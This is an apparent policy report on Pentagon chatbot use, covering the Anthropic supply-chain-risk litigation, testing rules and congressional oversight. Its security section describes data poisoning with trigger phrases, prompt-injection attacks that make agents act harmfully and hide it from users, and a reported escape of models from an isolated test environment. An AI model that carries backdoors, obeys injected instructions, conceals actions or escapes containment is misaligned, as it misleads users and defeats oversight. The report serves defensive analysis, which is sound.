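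The claim about weapons is plausible, because a model that changes its advice when someone rewords the question would be hard to trust with a weapon and no supervisor. But the crisis experiments tested written advice, not weapons, and the court's account of the facts gives no error rates for the use Anthropic ruled out. Neither restriction prevented Claude from suggesting targets for a person to approve, which it was reportedly doing in Maven on the first day of the Iran war.

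The Pentagon maintained that commanders, not a company, should decide how to use a tool within the law. Michael, its technology chief, said that at a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for any exception to a restriction. If they meant that literally, it would be unworkable in an attack lasting minutes. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to media reports in the court record, the operation was the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy.

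Parnell said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or for autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to the radio station WFMD. If so, the restrictions would have ruled out little that the military wanted to do, and the dispute was mostly about who sets the limits. But officials can change their intentions more easily than they can change a contract. As Warren pointed out in July, no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons, so "all lawful uses" would include them.

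"Lawful" is also a poor test of whether a chatbot is fit for a task. Asking an unreliable model to identify a ship's cargo breaks no law. xAI accepted the "all lawful uses" language in its agreement, and the eight companies that agreed to classified work in May accepted a similar standard. The Pentagon has not published the detailed terms, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the contracts also set accuracy requirements.

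### The supply-chain-risk label and the courts

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. According to the court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products could compromise national security systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential.

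Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the label. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, an order that government lawyers later conceded had no statutory basis. The formal designation, dated March 3, relied on two laws, and the company challenged it in two courts.

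In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled largely for Anthropic on August 27. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin held that openly insisting on contract terms is neither sabotage nor subversion, and that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

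Much of the California case concerned whether Anthropic could alter Claude during an operation. Michael had warned in March that the company might change the model or shut it off. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it had no access to deployed models. The government then cited instead the risk that the company might "poison" a future version, but conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin noted that the Pentagon had not explained in its record why its own tests would fail to detect such tampering.

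The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, has so far sided with the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the designation, citing the "active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 law that covers the risk of "any person" manipulating a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that the military would need new versions of Claude, because it could not use AI "trapped in amber", and reasoned that Anthropic shapes the model's behavior in each one.

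Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as aimed at deception and sabotage, not at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being labeled a security threat.

The majority's point about new versions applies to every supplier, since all developers shape their models through training. Grok's July 2025 posts show how a supplier's change can alter a model's output better than anything the Pentagon has shown about Claude, although xAI described that change as a mistake and it affected a service open to the public. This danger is a good reason to test each new version from any company, but a weaker reason to single out one that stated its restrictions openly.

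Both rulings stand for now because the two laws define the risk differently. ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) that the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law, and that the California decision remained in effect after the appeal. The label under the 2018 law still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

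## Security weaknesses when chatbots are connected to military systems

People other than the supplier can also change a chatbot's answers. Once the Pentagon connects a chatbot to documents, search tools and other software, it processes text written by many outsiders, some of whom may want it to fail. An attacker may then be able to make it give a false answer that looks like its other answers, so a security weakness can also make the chatbot unreliable.

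### From training data to action

Suppose a logistics officer asks a chatbot which of two ports can unload an armored brigade sooner. The developer trained the model largely on public web pages, where anyone could have planted false material (data poisoning). Search software then copies passages from port surveys and shipping notices into the conversation. An adversary could have poisoned those documents too, for example by altering a crane capacity figure. The adversary could also have hidden a sentence in one of them that the model wrongly treats as an instruction (prompt injection).

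An officer's question to a chatbot may contain a secret, such as the date of a move, and the system may store the question where other people can read it. The model could have a hidden flaw if an intruder or a dishonest employee tampered with it at the supplier. If the chatbot can book berths, its permissions may let it act on a wrong answer before anyone reads that answer.

In each case the officer may see only a clear paragraph recommending the second port. The model generates that paragraph the same way whether the passages are genuine or planted, so a confident tone is not evidence that the passages are reliable. Leakage can have the same effect if figures from another unit's conversation end up in this one.

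An attacker can also choose which questions the chatbot gets wrong, so a chatbot that answers 99% of test questions correctly could still give a wrong answer every time it is asked about a particular port.

### Poisoned training data and documents

Earlier research on poisoning usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that trained a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

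One hundred documents did not work, but 250 did at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so their share of the largest models' 260 billion training tokens was

250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The number of planted examples also mattered more than their share of the training data when the team taught a model to switch from English to German, and when it tuned existing models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

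The models behaved normally without the trigger, so a test that doesn't include it won't reveal the problem. This is one possible answer to Judge Lin's question of why the Pentagon's own tests might miss tampering by a supplier, but it applies to every supplier, not just Anthropic.

The experiment is weaker evidence about subtle falsehoods, because gibberish is easy to notice and Souly and colleagues did not try to plant a false belief, such as one about a missile's range. Further training on clean text weakened the German trigger, and the team did not test whether such triggers survive the safety training that commercial models go through.

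Poisoning the documents that a chatbot consults probably takes less effort, because one planted report may be enough if the search ranks it first. Intelligence services have long planted false reports for one another's analysts. An analyst who opens such a report can see who wrote it and may doubt it, but a chatbot's summary can omit the author. The wrong database entry in Minab was apparently an accident, but a deliberate change would have looked the same to anyone using the software.

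### Prompt injection

Well-designed conventional software keeps commands separate from data, so a payroll program doesn't carry out an instruction typed into the name field. A language model receives its standing instructions, the user's question and retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to ignore instructions in documents, which makes an attack that plants such instructions less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out.

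*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each participant controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a web page, and had to use it to make the model take a harmful action and keep any sign of that action out of its final answer. In one scenario, the model had to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of a summary that would otherwise look ordinary to the user.

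Participants successfully attacked every model, succeeding in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in roughly half of those cases its answer also met the requirement for concealment. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others. An adversary could therefore use public models to develop attacks that may also work against a military version it has never been able to test.

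The participants had advantages that a real attacker would usually lack. They could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks in a single exchange. A real attacker can make up for a low rate by planting many documents. If each has an independent probability p of working, the chance that at least one of n works is

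1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the attack in each document has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 39% for 100 documents and 92% for 500. In practice, attempts are not fully independent, because no attack succeeds on some tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a success rate against Claude Opus 5 of 0.4% for one attempt and 4.8% for 15, whereas 15 independent attempts would give 5.8%.

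Those results come from a newer set of attacks by Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition. Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5, with attack success rates of 0.1% after one attempt and 1.0% after 15. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic had an interest in publishing this comparison, although Gray Swan ran the tests. If the ranking is right, the Pentagon's move away from Claude may have left its classified networks with models that are easier to manipulate, but nobody has published results for the military versions. Reflection, one of the companies with a classified agreement, has entered its Beam model in a Gray Swan contest with prizes for successful injections, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

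Fixed sets of known attacks can make a model look safer than it is, so Gray Swan also built an automated attacker that improves with practice and gave it 200 attempts at each coding and computer-use task. For web browsing, Anthropic used attacks that people had developed against an older Claude model. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1, first without and then with added programs that look for injected instructions. In the browsing test, another program could block dangerous actions.

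| Task | Without added protection | With added protection |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, original attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Web browsing | 2.64% | 0% |

The attacker had practiced on the same 40 tasks used to measure the coding rates, so those rates are not forecasts. The browsing result is encouraging, but zero successes in 1,100 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, even if the attempts were independent.

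All of the stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A filter against cybersecurity misuse had redirected about 64% of the requests to the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The filter was meant to prevent misuse but had apparently made the system easier to attack, and a test of Fable 5.1 without the filter would have missed this. To find such weaknesses, the Pentagon would have to test its chatbots with the same filters, documents and connections that its staff use.

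### Leaks and new secrets

A chatbot can leak information if its search software has wider access than the person asking. Software that can open every file in a headquarters may copy a passage from a restricted file into the answer to a routine question, and the reader may not realize where it came from. Stored conversations can also leak. Warren noted in the March letter that hundreds of thousands of private Grok chats had appeared in Google search results in 2025. Those chats came from the public service, so they are weak evidence about a closed military version.

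Users can also put secrets into the wrong system, where copies may remain in chat records, search indexes and backups. *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes Gregory Touhill, a retired Air Force general who directs cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute: "Once it's in, it's part of the system." In April 2025, the Army blocked the Air Force's NIPRGPT from its networks, citing cybersecurity and data concerns.

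Unclassified facts can reveal a secret when combined. Fuel orders, canceled leave and a port booking may each be unclassified but together show when a brigade will depart. Executive Order 13526, which sets the rules for classification, lets officials classify a compilation if it reveals a connection that the separate items do not. Someone who assembles these facts by hand may notice what they reveal together. A chatbot on GenAI.mil could combine them in seconds, on a system not approved for classified data, and the user might paste the result into an ordinary email without realizing this.

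When a chatbot on a classified network mixes public and secret sources, the whole answer generally needs the protection given to its most sensitive source, which limits who can check it. A rumor from a public web page may also seem more credible in a secret report. In the Chinese ship incident, commanders reading the report probably couldn't tell whether public or secret material supported the claim about nuclear parts.

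### What isolated networks prevent

The Pentagon keeps its secret and top secret networks separate from the public internet. This prevents outsiders from simply logging in to a chatbot there and makes stolen files much harder to send out. The separation can also prevent a supplier from changing a model remotely, as the California court found for Claude.

Even on an isolated network, analysts have to bring in news reports, captured documents and allied intelligence, any of which may contain false information or a hidden instruction. A hidden instruction that can't make the chatbot send a file out of the network may still make it alter or delete the file, or leave a warning out of a summary. Isolation also doesn't remove the effects of poisoned training data, which are already in the model when it is installed, and it does little against an insider who already has access.

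Isolation can fail to contain a model. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Isolation also delays repairs, because staff must bring in a corrected model and test it before use.

### Agents that act

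Users of GenAI.mil built more than 40,000 agents in the first week after it introduced a tool for making them, according to Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google, which supplies the tool. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, had expected a handful. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (April 23, 2026) put the total at 100,000. That figure was probably already out of date, since the total was "hundreds of thousands" in the Department of War's May 1 release. The Google-sponsored page now puts it above half a million.

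These totals don't show what the agents can do. Many may be little more than saved instructions with a few documents attached, and those are about as risky as an ordinary chat. The danger is greater when an agent can both read private data and act for its user. If an agent can only summarize an inbox, an injected instruction can make the summary misleading, but if it can also send email, the same attack could forward the inbox to a stranger. Errors can also spread between agents, such as when one enters a false figure in a shared spreadsheet and others use it.

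The Army wants AI agents to help defend its networks. Army Cyber Command's Task Force Lexington has "mapped out" a whole cyber protection team made up of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026). Project Griffin, an Army pilot program, would have agents take in data from network sensors and automatically act against intruders. Some of that data records the intruders' activity, so intruders can influence what the agents process. They might use this to escape notice or to trick an agent into cutting off a computer the Army needs.

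Wayne Sok, an Army product manager for cyber defense, acknowledged the danger in Lawrence (2026), *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*, saying "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed". Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, argued that the Army would be at a disadvantage if it failed to match adversaries' use of AI. His argument is strong for attacks that move faster than people can respond, but weaker as a reason to give agents broad powers over work that can wait for human review.

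### Defenses and their limits

**Source tracking** means recording where each document came from and who changed it, and keeping that record with any passage the chatbot uses. If someone discovers a planted report, staff can use the record to find every analysis that relied on it. Staff can't tell from the record that a report from a trusted source is false. Developers also can't check billions of pages of training text as carefully.

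Under the principle of least privilege, software gets only the access it needs for a task. An agent that drafts travel claims doesn't need to open intelligence files. This is probably the most dependable defense, because it limits the damage even after an attack succeeds. But someone has to set suitable permissions for hundreds of thousands of agents, and the most useful agents often need the most access. Tight limits can also keep a search from opening relevant documents, leaving the answer incomplete without the reader knowing which documents were missed.

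Another approach is to separate data from instructions so that untrusted text can't control what an agent does. Dziemian and colleagues call for such designs, arguing that training models to resist attacks is not enough. In one design, the software works out the steps from the user's request before it opens any outside document, so a hidden instruction can't add a step. But a false fact can still get through. If one step is to copy a port's crane capacity into a report, the software will copy a planted figure. Fixed steps also suit routine paperwork better than an investigation, where each document may determine what to look for next.

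**Logging** records what an agent read and did, so that investigators can reconstruct an attack. The Army's request for Project Griffin requires a complete automated record of every action, a "master kill switch" that can stop pending actions within seconds, and an "undo" function. These requirements are sensible, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that such logs are often too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. A kill switch helps only if someone notices the attack in time. An undo function can reconnect a computer that an agent wrongly cut off, but it can't recover a leaked file or reverse the influence of a false report that a commander has already read.

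## How the Pentagon tests and approves chatbots

Before a chatbot runs on a military network, specialists check how it stores data, who can log in and how an attacker might break in. An official then has to sign an authorization to operate, which formally accepts the security risk. A secure chatbot can still make up facts, such as a ship's cargo, so a separate process called test and evaluation, with its own rules and staff, is meant to check whether its answers are good enough for a particular task. The Pentagon has published much more about the security of its chatbots than about the quality of their answers.

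### Security approval and answer quality

The Pentagon's CDAO describes the tools on GenAI.mil as "certified safe" for controlled unclassified information on its website. The phrase refers to data protection, but a sergeant using the portal could easily think it means the answers are reliable. Defense One reported that ChatGPT's approval in August followed "months of security testing". The Pentagon has not published error rates for any of the three models on the portal.

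Security approval applies to a particular setting. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper that compares how the services buy AI, Navy lieutenant Sean Courtney (2026) explains that an Army system approved for the office network needs a separate assessment before soldiers use it in the field. Answer quality also depends on the task, so a chatbot that drafts good award citations may still misread a cargo manifest.

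Security and reliability checks overlap where an attacker can change a chatbot's answers. A test of resistance to prompt injection, for instance, provides evidence about both, but not about the errors a model makes when no one is attacking it.

### What a sound test needs

A test has to start with a defined task, because a chatbot's accuracy varies with the task. Testers can check whether Gemini lists every item in a shipping manifest and adds none, but they can't usefully say whether it is accurate in general. Defining the task is difficult for general-purpose chatbots because users choose the tasks after the Pentagon has approved the tool. The Pentagon can't test every use, but it can test the most common and most dangerous ones and tell users which uses it hasn't tested.

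The test data also have to resemble what users will give the chatbot, including outdated regulations and units with similar names. The Pentagon's 2024 manual for testing AI requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data, according to Courtney. Otherwise a model could score well by reproducing answers from its training data. Developers train chatbots on much of the public web, so any test already online may be in that data.

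Testers need to set an acceptable error rate before they see the results, or they may be tempted to accept whatever rate they find. Courtney found that each service decides for itself how much evidence is enough, including how many trials to run. If the Air Force certifies a program that predicts engine failures, the Navy does not have to review the Air Force's evidence before testing the program for its ships.

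Because a person usually reads the chatbot's answer, the test should include people like the intended users. Testers can plant errors in some answers, as researchers did with the physicians in Pakistan, and count how many the users pass on. If 2% of a chatbot's answers contain a serious error and analysts catch half of those errors, 1% of the finished reports will be wrong. A test of the model alone would not measure how much the analysts improve or worsen the results.

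Testers have to repeat the work when the model, its standing instructions, its filters or its document collection changes. In December 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended changes to weapons testing that would suit chatbots too. The changes included involving testers early, testing repeatedly during development and collecting users' views throughout. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

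### How many trials are enough

Suppose the Pentagon wants to show that a chatbot makes a serious error in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers. If the true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, n has to be large enough that a chatbot with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect score:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

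n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

So the test needs about 3,000 trials without an error. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives a quick estimate of this number. A plan that allows one error needs about 4,740 trials, and one that allows two needs about 6,300.

Less demanding work requires fewer trials. Fifty-nine perfect answers rule out an error rate of 5% or more with the same confidence, which may be good enough for first drafts of award citations. That standard would be far too lax for a unit that issues 300 intelligence reports a day. Even if only 1 report in 1,000 contained an error, the unit would produce a faulty report about every three days before review.

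A chatbot can also meet the standard and still fail the test. If its true error rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, it has about a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without an error. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 74%. A supplier that wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore needs a model much better than the standard requires.

These calculations assume that the trials represent real use and that graders catch every error. Three thousand rewordings of ten questions would reveal little about how a chatbot answers other questions. If graders catch only 80% of errors, the test needs about 3,740 trials. Testers also have to search separately for hidden triggers.

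Grading takes most of the time. At half an hour per answer, five reviewers can grade 60 answers a day, so they would need 50 working days to grade 3,000. Twelve reviewers could finish in a month. This would cover one task and one version of one model. A computer can grade questions with fixed answers, such as a part number, almost instantly.

### Rules that remain and rules that have gone

In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI. It should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. To be reliable, a system should have well-defined uses, and the department should test its safety and effectiveness for those uses throughout its life. This principle covers much of what a chatbot test needs but does not set an acceptable error rate.

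In his January 2026 strategy memo (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth didn't withdraw the principles by name, but he told the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo. That includes the CDAO's earlier guidance on generative AI, which it can rewrite without asking Congress.

The strategy gives governance much less attention than speed. It sets a goal of deploying the latest models within 30 days of public release, but Courtney found that authorizations to operate routinely take three to six months or longer in all three services he studied. The strategy also calls for eliminating "blockers" to a list of activities that includes these authorizations and test and evaluation. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that Hegseth regards testing as one of the obstacles, though the passage could also be read as a plan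 to speed up testing.

The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board can therefore easily set aside the Pentagon's testing rules unless Congress has written them into law.

Hegseth ordered the CDAO to track how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and its "mission impact", which could include accuracy if the office defined it that way. He also gave the office 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity". The memo presents these benchmarks as a safeguard against ideological bias, but a good test of truthfulness would also catch some hallucinations.

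The CDAO's position gives it a reason to favor speed. It leads both AI adoption and responsible AI work, and its monthly reports to its superiors must focus on deployment speed. Andrew Mapes, a senior official there, said that the office's 2025 move under the Pentagon's technology chief had let it "move much more quickly", according to Federal News Network's *CDAO's Andrew Mapes on accelerating AI adoption departmentwide* (2026). The office may still test carefully, but reporting that its own flagship product was not ready would be awkward.

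Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's best-known rule on AI, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A chatbot that summarizes intercepts or suggests targets to a commander doesn't engage targets itself, so the directive generally doesn't cover it, even though a bad suggestion could lead to the same strike. The directive would matter if the Pentagon let a model's output control a weapon directly.

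President Trump ordered the directive updated by September 3, 2026, but did not ask for the update to cover software that only advises. In a June letter, Senator Ruben Gallego warned Hegseth about the risks of a rapid revision, including one that compressed testing (Gallego 2026). Michael Horowitz, the automation bias researcher and a former Pentagon official, thought an update made sense because the technology was changing fast, but noted that the update's content was unknown.

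National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden issued in October 2024, came closer to covering chatbots. The framework that accompanied it banned some uses of AI and identified others as "high-impact". Agencies had to test high-impact systems in realistic conditions, train users about automation bias and list high-impact uses in a yearly inventory. The inventory doesn't establish that a system works, but overseers can use it to learn which systems exist and request their test results.

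In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance. It called for a new policy by September 3 on governing AI in national security systems, with unspecified "reporting requirements". The policy is supposed to resemble the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate". Civilian agencies have to list their AI uses, but the Pentagon has been exempt, so whether an inventory requirement returns depends on how officials interpret "appropriate".

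### What the 2026 testing arrangements add

The new memorandum emphasizes speed, but it also requires AI to be reliable, meaning that it performs "as required, without failure, under given conditions", and to be robust outside those conditions. The Pentagon and the intelligence chief had until October 3 to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. If those methods specify tasks, sample sizes and acceptable error rates, they could fill the gap that Courtney found between the services. The White House also wants a test range for national security AI, subject to funding.

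Reactions to the memorandum differed sharply. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, said it removed guardrails on AI (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026). Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw the administration becoming more careful after its earlier hands-off approach. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Horowitz found more continuity with Biden's policy than change, and Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, argued that a standard is "only as good as the means to verify it". The critics are right that specific safeguards have gone, and the new testing duties are still mostly instructions to write rules.

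A separate executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary framework for the government to assess advanced models' cyber capabilities, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). The government can get access to a model up to 30 days before its release, as Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). A cyber assessment can help show whether a model could help someone break into a network, but it doesn't measure whether the model summarizes intercepts correctly. The version a developer submits may also lack the military version's instructions, filters and documents.

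Under Biden's policy, voluntary testing went through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency. The June memorandum moves more of the testing into the national security agencies. Their testers can use classified data and realistic missions, which civilian testers often can't, but outsiders will probably see fewer of the results.

### Cuts to the operational test office

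Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over poorly tested weapons. The office, which is independent of the people who buy weapons, judges whether those weapons work under realistic conditions. Its director reports to both the secretary of defense and Congress.

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end its contractor support. He said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and estimated that the cuts would save $300 million a year. Twenty of the 126 posts were already vacant, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

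The office has partly recovered. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) counted 45 posts in January 2026, just over a third of the original number. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives the same total for September 2025, so the recovery may have stalled. The office's cyber assessment program did better than most, regaining nine of its ten posts. But the reorganization eliminated the directorate for emerging technologies, the most natural place for expertise on AI.

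The office also oversaw fewer programs, down from 265 to 173, partly because some had finished testing or ended. But the number of programs per authorized post rose from about 2.1 to 3.8, not counting the lost contractors. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, some in areas they didn't know well, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. GAO reported no case of this happening.

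For chatbots, the effect of the cuts is mostly indirect. The office oversees weapon programs, which wouldn't normally include a chatbot that the Pentagon rents as a cloud service. But the office also issued the 2024 manual on testing AI, and its independence is valuable because the CDAO both promotes chatbots and helps set the rules for them. By July 31, 2026, the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026). If the office did examine a chatbot, the public might have trouble finding the results.

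### The argument for speed

The Pentagon's argument starts with competition. Hegseth's strategy calls military AI a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Courtney traces the Pentagon's effort to China's 2017 AI development plan, and the June memorandum warns that competitors are adopting the technology with little regard for human oversight. If Chinese staffs can plan in hours what American staffs plan in days, the benefits of careful testing may not make up for the lost time.

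Officials also argue that people learn what a tool is good for by using it. The strategy calls for putting AI "in operators' hands" and collecting their feedback within days. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has said the department used too little AI in the past. The CDAO describes its approach as taking "calculated risks". Laboratory testers can't anticipate everything three million people will try, so officials have a good reason to watch real use.

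The Pentagon uses several suppliers so that it doesn't depend on any one of them. An unnamed official told Vincent that the department wanted to avoid "AI vendor lock" and keep its flexibility. The dispute with Anthropic showed how disruptive losing a supplier can be. Having several models also helps with testing, because the Pentagon can withdraw one that fails while users still have others.

Perhaps the best argument for approving models quickly is that newer ones are often more accurate. The top scores on AA-Omniscience rose greatly in the year to December 2026, so an approval process that takes six months could leave staff using a noticeably worse model. But an update can also make a model worse in some respects. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, guessed more often than its predecessor. The Pentagon therefore needs to be able to retest models quickly if it is going to deploy updates quickly.

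Learning through use also works only if someone notices the errors. The analyst who wrote the report on the Chinese ship apparently saw nothing wrong with the chatbot's answer, so would have had no error to flag. In the usage figures, that conversation would have counted as successful adoption. The Pentagon could learn more by having reviewers check a random sample of real answers against the original documents, starting with uses where a mistake does little harm.

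Using several suppliers also requires more testing. Checking three models against the 1-in-1,000 standard would take about 9,000 graded answers for a single task. Speed is an advantage in a competition with China only if the output is sound, and the report on the Chinese ship was not sound.

Testing could take less time than it does now. Once testers have written 3,000 realistic questions and kept them secret, they can run a new model through them overnight, and only the grading remains. The Pentagon's goal is to deploy models within 30 days of release. If it kept that goal and developers gave military testers access 30 days before release, six reviewers could grade all 3,000 answers by that deadline. They would have to repeat some of the work if the developer changed the model just before release. During testing, staff could use the new model for emails and award packages and keep using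 the older, tested one for intelligence reports.

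## Letters from members of Congress and the Pentagon's replies

Several members of Congress have written to ask how the Pentagon tests and protects its chatbots. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth four letters about military AI between September 2025 and July 2026. Some of the questions covered relevant issues, including leaks, poisoned data, targeting errors and accuracy. No full reply to any of the letters appears to be public. Lawsuits, which can force the government to respond, have produced more information.

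### What a letter can compel

Any member of Congress can write to a cabinet secretary, who can answer fully, answer vaguely or ignore the letter. Any deadline in the letter is only a request. In 2017 the Justice Department advised that individual members have no authority to conduct oversight unless a committee or chamber delegates it to them. That included ranking members, the most senior members of the minority party on each committee. Members of both parties have complained about this, including Charles Grassley, the Republican who then chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee and who objected strongly.

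Like a letter from any other member, a committee chair's written request has no legal force, but it is harder to ignore. The armed services committees write the yearly defense law, and the Senate committee also considers nominees for senior Pentagon posts, so a chair can delay legislation or, in the Senate, nominations that the department wants. A chair can also call a hearing, where officials have to answer questions in public or be seen avoiding them. Each member usually has only a few minutes to ask questions but can send more in writing afterwards. Knowingly making a false statement in a committee investigation is a crime.

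A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Some committee chairs can issue one alone, while others need a majority vote of the committee, so in practice the majority party controls whether subpoenas are issued. A department can still resist. The president may claim executive privilege, a right to keep some internal discussions confidential. If the House or Senate holds an official in contempt, the Justice Department, which is part of the same administration, decides whether to prosecute. The House can also sue, but the case may take years.

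Republicans control both chambers until the new Congress begins in January 2027, so Warren has needed Republican support for any subpoena. That will change because Democrats won a Senate majority and 258 of the 435 House seats in November, according to Singh (2026), in *A Third Impeachment?*

Adam Smith of Washington State is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee. *Smith Statement on HASC Democrats' Priorities for the 120th Congress* (House Armed Services Committee Democrats, 2026) promises more public testimony from senior Pentagon officials and close scrutiny of contracts with private companies. Smith also wants to bring back a subcommittee for oversight and investigations. The statement does not mention AI, and its list of subjects begins with the Iran war, so oversight of chatbots will have to compete with other subjects for the committee's time. Smith also supports impeaching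 Hegseth, as Popli (2026) reported in *Why a Top House Democrat Now Supports Impeaching Trump and Hegseth*, which could make the Pentagon less willing to cooperate and the committee more dependent on subpoenas.

### Classification and commercial secrecy

Classification restricts what members can publish more than what they can learn. Members of the armed services committees regularly receive classified briefings. The Pentagon could tell Warren in a classified reply which models help select targets, but she could not then publish the answer. In the three letters of 2026, members therefore ask for unclassified answers "to the maximum extent practicable".

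In March 2026 Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, and five other Democrats wrote to six technology companies, including xAI, OpenAI and Google's parent, Alphabet. They asked which models each company had supplied to the Pentagon and at what classification levels, and said the companies could send this information by classified courier if necessary, according to *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers on AI Companies' Engagements* (2026), from Warner's office.

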